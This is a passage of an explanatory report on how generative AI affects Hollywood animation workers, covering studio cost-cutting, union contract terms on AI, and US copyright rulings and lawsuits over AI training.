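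The interviewees also said that when AI saved time, employers shortened deadlines or asked for more work. Some workers hid their use of AI because they feared looking expendable. If these accounts are typical, artists are already producing more without benefiting from it, which is roughly what a sceptic of Katzenberg's promise would expect. Twenty-odd interviews can't establish how common this is.

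Otis College reports in its annual update that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025, while the creative industries as a whole shrank. This would fit Katzenberg's view that creative people will remain in demand. However, the figure is partly a forecast from earlier trends. It also includes designers and photographers who work outside entertainment, so even if it is correct, the number of animators may not have grown.

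Other research is even less specific. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis describes a study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* that used Gallup's workforce surveys and federal data. It found little evidence so far that generative AI had broadly reduced artists' earnings. But the study covers many kinds of artists, and earnings alone don't show how many people, such as animators, have left their profession. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that 48.6% of American video creators used generative AI substantially for visual effects, and that more of their effort now went into choosing and directing. Adobe sells such tools, and it studied how people work rather than how many have jobs.

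A convincing study would follow several hundred animators and effects artists for a few years, recording their employers' use of AI and each person's hours and pay. Without one, the fairest reading is that AI has caused a small part of the losses since 2022 and that its share is probably growing.

### Skydance and Disney

Skydance shows why a studio might not spend its savings on more films. Ellison's company completed its $111 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 and now owes $87 billion. In November it announced plans to save at least $6 billion a year within three years, as Lang (2026) reported in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*. If the company paid 6% interest on its debt, the interest alone would take $5.2 billion a year. (The 6% is only an illustration.)

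The company expects to save $2.2 billion on corporate operations, $1.4 billion on technology, $1.4 billion on outside contractors and suppliers, and $1 billion on marketing. Most of these savings come from combining duplicate businesses. C21Media's *Skydance lays out $6bn savings plan* lists two streaming services, two large groups of cable channels and two studio groups, and the company also has three animation studios. Skydance expects AI to help with administration and programming, but hasn't disclosed how much of the $6 billion depends on it.

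The target also excludes savings from using AI to make films, which Ellison expects to come later. He thinks AI could change film-making more than computer effects did in the 1990s. He insisted that AI "is a tool for artists and will never be a replacement for them," but he didn't promise to keep any particular number of artists. His statement could be literally true at a studio that employed a tenth as many, provided those who remained used AI.

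Like Katzenberg, Ellison argued that cheaper production could encourage studios to take more risks with original films. *Skydance CEOs Tease 'Aggressive' Content Investment, 'Difficult Decisions' to Come* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that in October he told employees the companies were combining "to build for growth" and warned them of difficult decisions. By the time of the November announcement, the company had offered buyouts and confirmed layoffs. These cuts are evidence of how a merger affects jobs, rather than how AI does. But a company that promises shareholders it will pay down debt will find it hard to spend the savings from cheaper animation on films that might fail.

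Disney has been cutting jobs for longer. It announced 7,000 cuts in 2023, mostly to reverse its losses on streaming. In May 2024 Pixar, which Disney owns, laid off about 175 people, or 14% of its staff, as it stopped making series for Disney's streaming service and returned to focusing on films. Disney cut several hundred more jobs in June 2025, many of them in film and television marketing. When Disney announced its agreement with Adobe in November 2026, Lang wrote of continuing layoffs.

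At the same time, Disney has been hiring people who know about AI. Karandeep Anand, who used to run the chatbot company Character.AI, became Disney's first chief technology officer, and Disney set aside about $180 million to hire people who had worked for him there. That would pay 1,200 artists $150,000 each for a year. Disney hasn't said that the layoffs paid for the recruits, and its retreat from streaming is a simpler explanation for the Pixar cuts. But its choices suggest that it expects to need more people who know about AI.

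### Film-makers with no studio

Lang objected that Katzenberg had barely explained how the gains from AI would become work for the artists it displaces. The best reply on Katzenberg's behalf is that those artists may benefit by making their own films, whatever the studios do with their savings. A storyboard artist who has spent ten years drawing other people's stories usually has one of her own but no way to raise $50 million to film it. If she could make it for $500,000 with a few friends, she would no longer have to persuade a studio to hire her.

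This reply avoids the problem of dividing a fixed amount of work. When a studio uses AI on a film it was going to make anyway, the film needs less labour. When London's team made *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the alternative was probably no film and no jobs. All the work on such a film is additional, even if a studio would have used far more. The new film-makers may also tell stories that no studio would risk, which would benefit audiences even if it does little for employment.

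But it would take many small films to replace the work in large ones. If a film like London's employs 31 people for a year, it would take between 23 and 35 of them to provide as much work as one DreamWorks film did in 2014. Making up for the 104,000 production jobs lost since 2022 would take more than 3,300 such films a year. Cinemas couldn't give most of them a proper release, so they would have to find an audience online, where they would compete with everything else uploaded there.

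The new jobs could also go to different people. The crew of *Hell Grind* was in Kazakhstan, and AI helps small teams anywhere compete with artists in Burbank. A 50-year-old lighting artist with a mortgage in Los Angeles may be no more likely to get one of the new jobs than the pit musicians were to become projectionists. If she started her own film, she would have to live without a salary for a year or more and then hope that the film sold.

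Politano describes a similar change in music. The internet made songs almost free to copy, and eventually a month's access to nearly all recorded music cost about as much as one Metallica album had in 2000. Recordings earned the industry less than they had at the height of the CD, and musicians increasingly used them to advertise concerts, which they could still charge for. The comparison isn't exact, because the internet reduced the cost of copying songs rather than making them. But if AI leads to a similar glut of films, independent film-makers will need another way to earn a living from them, and few animators will be able to do so through live performances.

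## What terms have unions and artists won?

Katzenberg writes that "the terms are everything." Hollywood's unions have been bargaining over them since 2023, and writers, actors, directors and animation artists now all have AI clauses in their contracts. Actors and writers have the strongest protection, while animation artists, the letter's main audience, have the weakest.

### How Hollywood unions bargain

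Most studios negotiate through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains on behalf of hundreds of companies at once. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) lists these companies, including Amazon Studios, an Apple company, Paramount, and many small firms that exist to make a single production.

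American law requires a union and the companies to bargain in good faith over pay and working conditions, but it doesn't require them to agree. If they agree on a contract, the union's members vote on it. The contract sets minimum terms for everyone it covers, and stars can get better terms through their agents. Unions usually promise not to strike while a contract is in force, so they have the most bargaining power over AI when their contract is about to expire.

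The writers' contract runs until May 2030 and the actors' until June 2030. The directors also signed for four years instead of the usual three. The main animation contract ends on 31 July 2027, according to The Animation Guild's *Contracts & Wages*, so animators can renegotiate about three years before the others. These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so Katzenberg's new animation studio will have to give its artists union terms only if it signs one.

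### The 2023 strikes

The Writers Guild was preparing for contract talks when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Written By, the Guild's magazine, writers watched with "grim anticipation" while studios were already making fewer writers do more work. The Guild asked for limits on AI, and the studios offered an annual meeting to discuss technology. Writers went on strike in May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days (DLA Piper, 2023). Actors joined them in July and struck for 118 days.

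Under the Writers Guild's contract, a studio has to tell a writer if material it gives her came from AI, and it can't make her use AI to write. If it gives her an AI-generated screenplay to improve, it has to pay her as though she had started from nothing, and the AI draft can't reduce her credit. A studio therefore saves little by generating a bad script and hiring a person to fix it. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees, and executives can generate as many outlines as they like before hiring anyone, so the website Showbiz411 exaggerated when it headlined its reprint of the Guild's summary *A.I. Banned*.

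The strike also won minimum staffing for television writers' rooms. This may protect more jobs than the AI clauses do, because a studio has to hire the minimum number of writers whatever its reason for wanting fewer.

Actors were most worried about digital replicas, computer-made copies of a real person's face, body or voice. The studios agreed to get an actor's consent for a replica and to describe how they would use it. If the replica performs scenes the actor could have performed in person, they pay her for the days she would have worked. However, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, told members that a producer could still refuse to hire someone who wouldn't agree to a scan. It added that producers had also required scans as a condition of employment before the contract, but less openly.

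Directors settled in June 2023 without a strike. Their contract requires that a person do a director's work. Studios must also consult directors before using generative AI for creative elements, and must meet with the union twice a year. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) attributes this milder language to the small threat AI then posed to directors' jobs.

### What changed in 2026

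The writers reached their 2026 agreement after less than a month of talks, Ulaby (2026) reported for NPR in *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*. They bargained mainly over their health fund, which was running short of money. The companies promised the fund $280 million in new contributions. The union accepted a four-year contract to get the increases it needed, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*.

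The writers kept all the AI terms they had won in 2023 and added one rule. If a studio sells an outside company the right to train a publicly available AI model on writers' scripts, the studio has to notify the Guild. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", but writers may still not be paid.

The rule doesn't cover models that a studio trains for its own use, so Disney's agreement with Adobe for custom models probably falls outside it. A studio that licensed scripts to Katzenberg's start-up might have to give notice, depending on whether a model sold to professional film-makers counts as "public-facing".

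Actors gained more, and 91.4% of those who voted approved the deal, according to Screen Daily. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes. A studio can now build a replica from footage it has already shot, without scanning the actor, and the contract makes clear that the actor has the same rights over it as over a scanned one. If a studio uses a replica it didn't make, it has to pay at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals (the payments actors receive when a film is shown again). For films that start shooting from July 2027, it will also need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language, which the 2023 contract let it do without asking.

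Studios also agreed not to use an actor's replica during a strike if that use requires her consent and she could have refused to work. Without this rule, a studio could outlast a strike by generating new performances from old ones, which record companies could not do during the 1940s recording ban.

The hardest argument was over "synthetics", AI-generated performers that look human but don't copy any identifiable person. The best known is Tilly Norwood. Many in the industry expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would require a producer who used a synthetic to pay into a fund what a human would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*).

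The studios agreed not to cast a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. A producer has to notify the union and bargain over each case. If the producer breaks these rules, the union can ask an arbitrator for more money than a human would have earned. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the first few arbitrators will largely decide how much this protects actors. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will put producers off. A month is a serious obstacle for a television series on a tight schedule, but less of one for a producer who has a year to plan.

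The directors' new contract requires directors to oversee any footage made by AI, according to the Miami Herald. Studios must notify the union if they license a director's work to train AI, and they will pay for a programme to teach directors AI skills. The union also represents assistant directors, who organise the work on set and may have less to do if a scene no longer needs a set.

The table shows the main terms in force in December 2026. The animation column describes Disney's contract with its artists.

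| | Writers | Actors | Directors | Disney animation artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs consent? | Using AI to write | Making a replica, and most uses of it | Nothing, but studios must consult them | Scanning their face or voice |
| What must the studio disclose? | AI material it gives them; sales of scripts for AI training | Planned use of a replica; any synthetic; sales of performances for AI training | Sales of their work for AI training | That they may have to use generative AI |
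| What does it pay? | The full fee, even if they start from an AI draft | Fees for replica performances, with residuals in some cases | Their usual pay | Their usual pay for the hours they work |
| Can AI replace them? | In part, but the studio saves little by it | Only if a synthetic adds "significant additional value" | Not as director | Yes |

### What animation artists have

Animation artists were mid-contract in 2026 and gained nothing from that year's talks. Their main agreement dates from 2024. The AI clauses in their separate Disney agreement, which The Animation Guild (2026) has published in full, have applied since June 2025.

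The biggest difference from the writers' contract is that Disney "may require employees to use any AI System". Disney can also require them to work on what the system produces. It must give written notice to an artist who might have to use generative AI, and discuss the decision with her if she asks and the schedule allows. Her work stays under the union contract, and using AI can't reduce her credit.

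Disney must tell animation writers if a script it gives them came from AI, but the contract has no such rule for artists who receive AI-generated designs. The main agreement has a similar gap. Cartoon Brew quotes Matt Braly, who created the Disney series *Amphibia*, complaining that a studio could give a storyboard artist an AI-generated script and leave her to fix it as she drew, "for no extra compensation". A screenwriter asked to fix the same script would receive the fee for a whole new screenplay.

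Animation artists have better protection than actors in one respect. Disney can't scan an artist's face or voice without her consent, make that consent a condition of employment, or punish her for refusing. But an animator's drawings are much more useful than her face to a studio that wants to replace her, and the contract doesn't require her consent to train a model on them. *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* reports that artists can't prevent such training under the main agreement either.

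The Disney contract describes training as the "preferred method" of dealing with AI's effects and promises a committee to organise it. The signed text does not specify who will pay, and has only a note in square brackets about discussing a "funding mechanism".

Many artists saw these weaknesses in 2024. Three members of the union's negotiating committee said they would vote against the main agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild board defends contract deal as some members critique AI terms* (2024). One of them, Michael Rianda, director of *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, objected mainly that the union had not won minimum crew sizes, which would have directly limited job losses. Members approved the contract with 76.1% of the vote, compared with 99% for the writers' contract after their strike.

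### If Disney generates a scene

Suppose a Disney film has a shot of a crowd crossing a bridge, and that an animator would need four 40-hour weeks to animate it. At the union minimum of $64.93 an hour since November 2026, her work would cost $10,389. Her supervisor thinks that a video model could produce the shot with one week of her time. (The wage is from the contract, but the hours are invented.)

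If Disney wants an artist covered by the contract to operate an AI model, it has to tell her in writing beforehand. If she asks and there's time, Disney has to discuss its decision and let her suggest another way to make the shot. It has to pay her normal rate for the week. If someone sues over the result, Disney generally has to cover her legal costs, provided she followed its rules. It can't make her hand over her prompts, the instructions she gives the model, in a way that causes another artist covered by the contract to lose their job.

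Disney can then reject her suggestion and order her to use the model. She earns $2,597 for the shot, and the contract gives her no share of the $7,792 Disney saves on her labour. She loses three weeks' pay unless Disney has other work for her.

The animator has even fewer rights if her supervisor gives the crowd shot to a colleague, because Disney only owes notice to the person who may have to use the model. The AI clauses don't require the studio to ask her before training the model on her earlier work, or to tell audiences how it made the shot. In a live-action film, by contrast, a studio would need the consent of real extras to fill the bridge with digital copies of them.

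The union can ask Disney to negotiate over the effect on its members. It can also raise the matter at a twice-yearly meeting, where Disney has to identify important new AI systems that may affect members. Up to eight union representatives may attend, but they have to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they may learn about a system and be unable to warn the artists it will affect. If Disney failed to give notice, the union could go to arbitration and perhaps win money, but the arbitrator has "no authority to prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System".

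If the model eventually took over the animator's job, older rules on technological change would apply. The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2025) contains Sony's version, which gives the studio an "unrestricted right" to introduce new technology. If that technology permanently displaces an artist, she gets one week's pay after one or two qualifying years, three weeks' pay after five to nine, and five weeks' pay after ten or eleven. A year normally qualifies only if she worked at least 200 days of it. At Disney's minimum wage for an animator, five weeks' pay is about $13,000.

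Few artists who lose work to AI are likely to receive even that. Studios often hire for one film at a time, and an artist who isn't rehired would struggle to prove that a video model had displaced her. Sony also owes her nothing under this clause if she turns down retraining for a job that pays as well as her old one.

### The Kennedy group's framework

The group that Kathleen Kennedy convened has tried to settle how much control artists need before AI counts as their tool. It first met at the artist Refik Anadol's Los Angeles studio in November 2023, days after the actors' strike ended. It later moved to the American Film Institute, whose dean, Susan Ruskin, organised the meetings with Kennedy. Rushfield was not free to name everyone, but the participants he names include Mira Lane, a vice-president at Google, and Bryn Mooser, whose production company Asteria works with AI. About 120 people,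 including union representatives, attended a larger meeting in August 2026. Jon Avnet, who chairs the directors' union's AI committee with Christopher Nolan, led one of the discussions.

The framework divides the use of AI in finished footage into three categories, so that the industry stops treating all AI as the same. "Utility" tools do jobs with a correct answer, such as removing noise from a picture. In "human generative workflows", artists control generative models closely and correct the results at each step. "Machine generative" footage comes from prompts alone. The group hopes productions will eventually use these categories in their credits and dealings with unions.

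Its main example of the middle category is the Google DeepMind short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, whose team of about 45 painted over results they didn't like and then retrained their models. *Hell Grind* would probably count as machine generative, unless its makers controlled the images more closely than the large number of clips they rejected suggests.

The framework is voluntary. Rushfield calls it "an argument, not yet an industry standard", and its authors present it as an invitation to discussion. It doesn't cover training data, consent or what should happen to people who lose their jobs, which its authors say need separate talks. A studio could therefore cut its artists from 450 to 45 and still meet the group's standard of human control.

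The categories could still be useful to unions. Disney's contract requires the same notice whether an artist uses a custom model to finish her own painting or types a description of a whole shot, although the second is a much greater threat to her colleagues. In 2027 the animators could ask for stricter rules only on prompted footage, which studios might find easier to accept than limits on all generative AI.

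### Did the strikes win these terms?

Writers and actors won most of their protection from AI through the 2023 strikes. Before the writers walked out, the studios offered them only an annual meeting about technology. Five months later, the studios agreed to rules on disclosure, credit and pay. The directors, who didn't strike, mostly got a right to be consulted. They may have wanted less, and they also benefited from the writers' strike, because the studios were eager to show they could reach a deal with at least one union.

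Unions later won some AI terms without a strike, often by building on what earlier strikes had won. In 2024 the actors who voice television cartoons won their first AI protections, including a requirement that producers bargain before replacing them with a synthetic voice. SAG-AFTRA told members that it had won these protections "without a strike" but had built on the film and television contract, which had taken a 118-day strike. Video-game performers struck for almost a year from July 2024, mainly over AI, and won the right to suspend consent for new uses of their digital replicas during a strike. Film actors won a similar rule in 2026 without striking.

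None of the three big unions went on strike in 2026. Their agreements improved the likelihood of "long-term labor peace", according to the Associated Press (2026). The studios made concessions on consent and notice, which cost them relatively little, but they refused the Tilly Tax and didn't promise writers a share of the money from AI training. The unions might have won more by striking, but their members might also have lost months of wages for little gain, with production already shrinking and the writers' health fund in trouble.

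The animators came closest to following Katzenberg's advice to negotiate, but they won the least. In 2024 hundreds of them marched on Netflix, DreamWorks and Warner Bros., according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Members Ratify New Contract* (2024), but they didn't strike or vote to authorise a strike. Their terms were much like those the directors had accepted in 2023. Kelly Lynne D'Angelo, another of the dissenting negotiators, argued that rejecting the deal could give the union leverage to get more. The union's board replied that larger unions with more leverage hadn't solved the problem through contracts either.

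The board may have been right that a strike would achieve little. When actors strike, filming stops the same day. But an animated film takes years to make, so audiences might not notice an animators' strike for a long time, and studios can send much of the work abroad. Video models will make it even easier for studios to manage without the strikers. The agreement on replicas limits this danger for actors, but animators have no similar promise that studios won't replace them during a strike with models trained on their drawings. They could ask for one in 2027, along with minimum crew sizes, and would be more likely to get both if the studios believed they were prepared to strike.

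## Does copyright law give artists bargaining power?

Animation artists' contracts let studios train AI on their drawings without asking, so artists who want to be asked or paid have to rely on something else, most obviously copyright. A developer has a reason to negotiate with a copyright owner if training on her work without permission is illegal, or if a court might well rule that it is. If the law clearly allows such training, she has little bargaining power because the developer can already use her work for free.

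Katzenberg told artists to negotiate while American judges were still working out which of these is true. They had not settled the question by 5 November 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. (Copyright offers almost nothing on credit, the other term he recommends, because American law doesn't generally require someone who uses a drawing to name the person who drew it.)

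### What the threat of a lawsuit is worth

A developer that doesn't want to buy a licence can take its chances in court. Roughly, the most it should pay to avoid being sued is

(chance of losing × cost of losing) + legal fees saved

An American copyright owner who registered her work in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. If a developer trained a model on 1,000 films and thinks it has a 30% chance of having to pay $150,000 for each, it should be willing to spend up to $45 million on a licence, plus what it would save in legal fees. The owners could also ask the court to take the model off the market, which might cost the developer far more.

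An illustrator who had registered 20 drawings could claim $3 million at most. The minimum award would be $15,000, which wouldn't pay for the first few weeks of a lawsuit against a large technology company. Many illustrators have never registered anything, and an American artist normally can't sue over a work until she has registered it. An illustrator's best hope is a class action, in which lawyers sue on behalf of thousands of people and take their fees from the winnings.

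### How fair use works

The developers' main defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment, such as quoting a novel in a review or parodying a song. Judges weigh four factors, and no single one settles every case.

| Factor | What the judge asks | How it might apply to a video model trained on animated films |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Is the new use commercial, and how different is its purpose? | The developer says it built a tool for making new pictures; the studio says the tool makes entertainment, like the films |
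| Nature of the work | Is the original imaginative or factual? | Animated films are highly imaginative, which favours the studio |
| Amount used | Did the user take more than the purpose required? | The developer copied whole films, but says training requires it |
| Effect on the market | Does the use reduce the value of the original? | The model may produce films that compete with the ones it learned from |

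Lawyers call a use transformative if it has a new purpose or character. The first factor of the fair use test has often decided whether a use is fair, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, judges have had to weigh how different the new use is against how commercial it is.

Judges disagree most about what counts as harm to the market. A model can harm a film-maker by producing thousands of competing cartoons, even if none of them copies hers. It can also cost her the fee she would have charged for a training licence. Developers call the lost-fee argument circular, because she is entitled to the fee only if the law already requires a licence. Her argument gets somewhat stronger as more companies buy training licences, since she can then point to a real market in which she is losing sales.

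### What judges have decided

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other in June 2025 on chatbots trained on books. William Alsup decided that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had made fair use of the books it trained on. He saw no more harm in competition from the chatbot's writing than from schoolchildren who had learned to write well. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate websites and keep them in a permanent library.

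Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge approved the deal in July 2026, that it pays about $3,000 a book, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. At $750 each, Anthropic would have owed about $360 million for those books, and at $150,000 each about $72 billion, enough to ruin most companies. A developer facing that range has good reason to settle even if it expects to owe an amount near the bottom.

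The $3,000 compensated owners for piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of training. Alsup ruled that Anthropic acted lawfully when it bought printed books, scanned them and trained on the scans. Under his ruling, a developer can pay for one copy of a novel and owe the author nothing more. Films may be harder to get this way, because copying a Blu-ray disc normally means breaking its encryption, which a separate law generally forbids.

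The other judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but he wrote that they had made the wrong arguments and offered almost no evidence about the market. He thought that training would often be illegal where the model could flood the market with competing work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both judges ruled only on the facts before them. Chhabria's theory is more useful to film-makers because a video model can produce huge numbers of cartoons, but film-makers would still have to prove that those cartoons were taking their audience.

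The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer on 29 September 2026, six days after Katzenberg's letter. The developer, Ross Intelligence, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using questions adapted from Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of points in court opinions. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, but the judges held that this made little difference because Ross had used them to build a product with the same purpose as Westlaw. The judges also noted that Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, and said that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

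Madigan's article for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, is titled *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). If judges focus on what the product is for rather than on the training, a model sold to people who make animated films looks quite like a competitor of the films it learned from. But Ross's software generated no new text, and it was designed to replace one service. A video model can produce videos that resemble none of its training data, so its developer has a stronger argument that the use is transformative. The ruling also doesn't bind judges in California or New York, where most generative AI cases are.

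The next important decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a dozen combined cases brought by *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial.

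In November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists who filed them. The actors' and writers' unions supported the publishers. Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, filed with the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh, and argued that AI training licences are workable. Midjourney, which makes image and video generators, supported OpenAI, and so did Runway, a video-model company whose licensing partner is the film studio Lionsgate.

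### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. That month the three also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company with a video model called Hailuo. The studios say Midjourney's customers can get pictures of Bart Simpson or Darth Vader by asking for them. Midjourney says fair use allows it to train on pictures of copyrighted characters.

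The studios accuse Midjourney of copying their films and pictures to train its models, and of using those models to produce new copies of their characters. If a model trained on *Shrek* draws an ogre that looks nothing like Shrek, the only copying happened in training. If it draws Shrek, the studio can put the picture next to a frame of the film, and a jury can see the resemblance without an expert. Fair use is also harder to argue when someone might use the picture in place of a real one from the studio.

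If a court ruled only against Midjourney's output, and not its training, the company could block the names of famous characters, filter its results, and keep using the same models without paying for training. That might satisfy Disney, but it would do very little for animators. Copyright protects particular drawings and characters but not a way of drawing, so a model that had learned an animator's timing for a double take could keep using it on characters nobody owns.

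In autumn 2026 the studios and Midjourney were still gathering evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September requiring Midjourney to hand over a complete copy of the images and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image models. Someone at the company must swear that nothing is missing. The studios should then be able to find out which of their films Midjourney used, which individual artists can rarely do for their own work. Only the studios' outside lawyers and experts control the copy, so an animator won't be able to search it for her own drawings.

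Midjourney has also asked the judge to throw out the claim that it is responsible for copying by its customers. It relies on a Supreme Court decision from March 2026 that limited the liability of internet providers for their subscribers' piracy. The studios reply that companies can still be liable for deliberately promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Even if Midjourney wins this argument, it will still face the claim that it copied the films itself.

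Midjourney argues that if the studios suing it also train AI on material they haven't licensed, they are doing in private what they accuse it of. In June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to disclose some of their own AI use, and Midjourney then asked for more, including any image models they had developed for internal work such as storyboards. Midjourney hasn't proved that the studios train on unlicensed material, and their lead lawyer, David Singer, called its demands a fishing expedition. Artists outside the studios also have an interest in the answer, because any unlicensed material could include their work.

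According to Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, Singer has also said that the studios want Midjourney to stop copying their films and programmes but don't want to shut it down or stop AI. By Katzenberg's standard, then, Disney is bargaining over terms.

### Who owns an animator's drawings?

A studio owns its animators' drawings because under American law they are works made for hire, and the employer is considered their author. A drawing that a studio commissions from a freelancer for a film is also a work made for hire if both sides sign a document saying so, and studios take care to get the signature.

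An animator therefore can't sue a developer for training on what she drew for the studio, and she can't reclaim the rights later. Authors who sign away a copyright can normally reclaim it after 35 years, but Congress excluded works made for hire from that rule.

Individual writers got a share of the Anthropic settlement because novelists usually keep their copyrights and license them to publishers. For most trade books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher, or about $1,500 each before lawyers' fees. If Midjourney paid the studios $1.5 billion, the law would not entitle the animators to any of it. A studio could still share the money voluntarily or under a contract.

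Many animators also make work of their own, such as webcomics or sketchbooks, and have the same rights to it as any other artist. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has designed characters for Marvel films, and other illustrators brought a class action against Midjourney, Stability AI and other companies in 2023. A judge let their main copyright claims go ahead in August 2024. Ortiz can sue over the paintings she owns, but if a developer trained on her Marvel designs, which may be better known, Disney would decide whether to sue.

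### Can a studio own an AI-made film?

Copyright law also gives artists some bargaining power, because a studio that replaces too many of them may not own the copyright to the result. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The case concerned a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his software had made by itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

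Copyright in work made with AI depends on how much a person contributes. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the tools then available, writing prompts alone was not enough. The same prompt can produce very different pictures, so the person who wrote it hasn't decided what the picture looks like. People can own the copyright in what they add to AI material, such as their own drawings that remain visible in the result, and in how they select and arrange the material. The Office had taken the same approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. Its author, Kris Kashtanova, kept the copyright in the words and the layout but not in the individual images.

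Suppose a studio made a film like *Hell Grind* entirely from prompts. Nobody could legally copy the whole film, because people wrote the script and edited the shots. But a rival might be able to copy a generated shot, or put a generated monster on a lunch box, without paying. That would worry Disney a great deal, since it earns money from its characters for decades through toys and theme parks, but it would matter much less to a company that expected to earn everything from a film in its first month.

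The obvious precaution is to have an artist draw each important character before using a model. The makers of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* worked roughly this way, and the Kennedy group's distinction between closely controlled and prompted footage resembles the one the Copyright Office draws. But this might take only a few designers. In a shot of a crowd crossing a bridge, a studio loses very little if it doesn't own the copyright in each passer-by, so copyright gives it little reason to keep the animator who used to draw them.

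### What the studios have licensed

On 11 December 2025, Disney agreed to let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 of its characters for three years. The agreement also included Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI. In the same week, Disney sent Google a letter accusing it of copying Disney characters with AI, so the headline of Roytburg's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (2025), overstates how far the deal settled the conflict.

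The deal lasted about three months, until OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was dropping Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI was going to pay for the characters entirely in warrants, which are rights to buy its shares later at a set price. Disney's announcement mentioned "the rights of creators" but promised no part of the warrants to the artists who had designed the characters. Hollywood's unions "were not impressed", according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026).

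Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, has gone further than Disney by licensing its films for training. In September 2024 it agreed to let Runway build a custom model from its library. A year later TheWrap reported that the project was struggling, partly because the library was too small to train a good model on its own. Lionsgate then expanded the partnership in June 2026, when it took a stake in Runway and planned AI-generated short films based on its franchises (Chitwood, 2026, *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*). Lionsgate has announced no share for the artists who worked on the films.

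Investors don't seem convinced that a library gives a studio much protection. Anson Funds, a shareholder that wants Lionsgate to prove itself or find a buyer, says the share price falls whenever a new video model comes out. Dina (2026), in *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser*, describes Lionsgate's 20,000 titles as either the problem or the answer. If a developer needs far more footage than any one studio owns, it can probably do without a particular studio's library.

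Studios keep storyboards, 3D characters, separate layers and rejected versions from years of production. The public has never seen most of this material, and developers can't get it by copying finished films. Even if training is fair use, a developer has to ask the studio for these files. They may be the most valuable thing a studio can license, and they are largely animators' work.

Threats sometimes also lead to deals. In February 2026 Disney accused ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, of using Disney characters without permission in its video model Seedance. By August a Hollywood studios' group had signed an AI agreement with ByteDance, according to World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance*. Individual artists have no comparable company or group to make threats and negotiate deals for them.

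### The letter from 400 artists

In March 2025 more than 400 film-makers, actors and musicians, including Blanchett, Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, signed an open letter to the White House. OpenAI and Google had asked the government to support their freedom to train on copyrighted work, and OpenAI said America needed this freedom to stay ahead of China. The signatories wanted the government to leave copyright protection as it was, arguing that AI companies worth billions of dollars could afford to negotiate licences, as other businesses do. Katzenberg admires Sousa for this kind of lobbying, and his letter would later ask for much the same terms.

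The Copyright Office gave artists some support in May 2025, when it reported that some AI training would qualify as fair use and some would not. The next day President Trump fired its head, Shira Perlmutter, who is still challenging her dismissal in court. In July Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. The White House repeated in March 2026 that it considered training legal, but said it would leave the matter to the courts.

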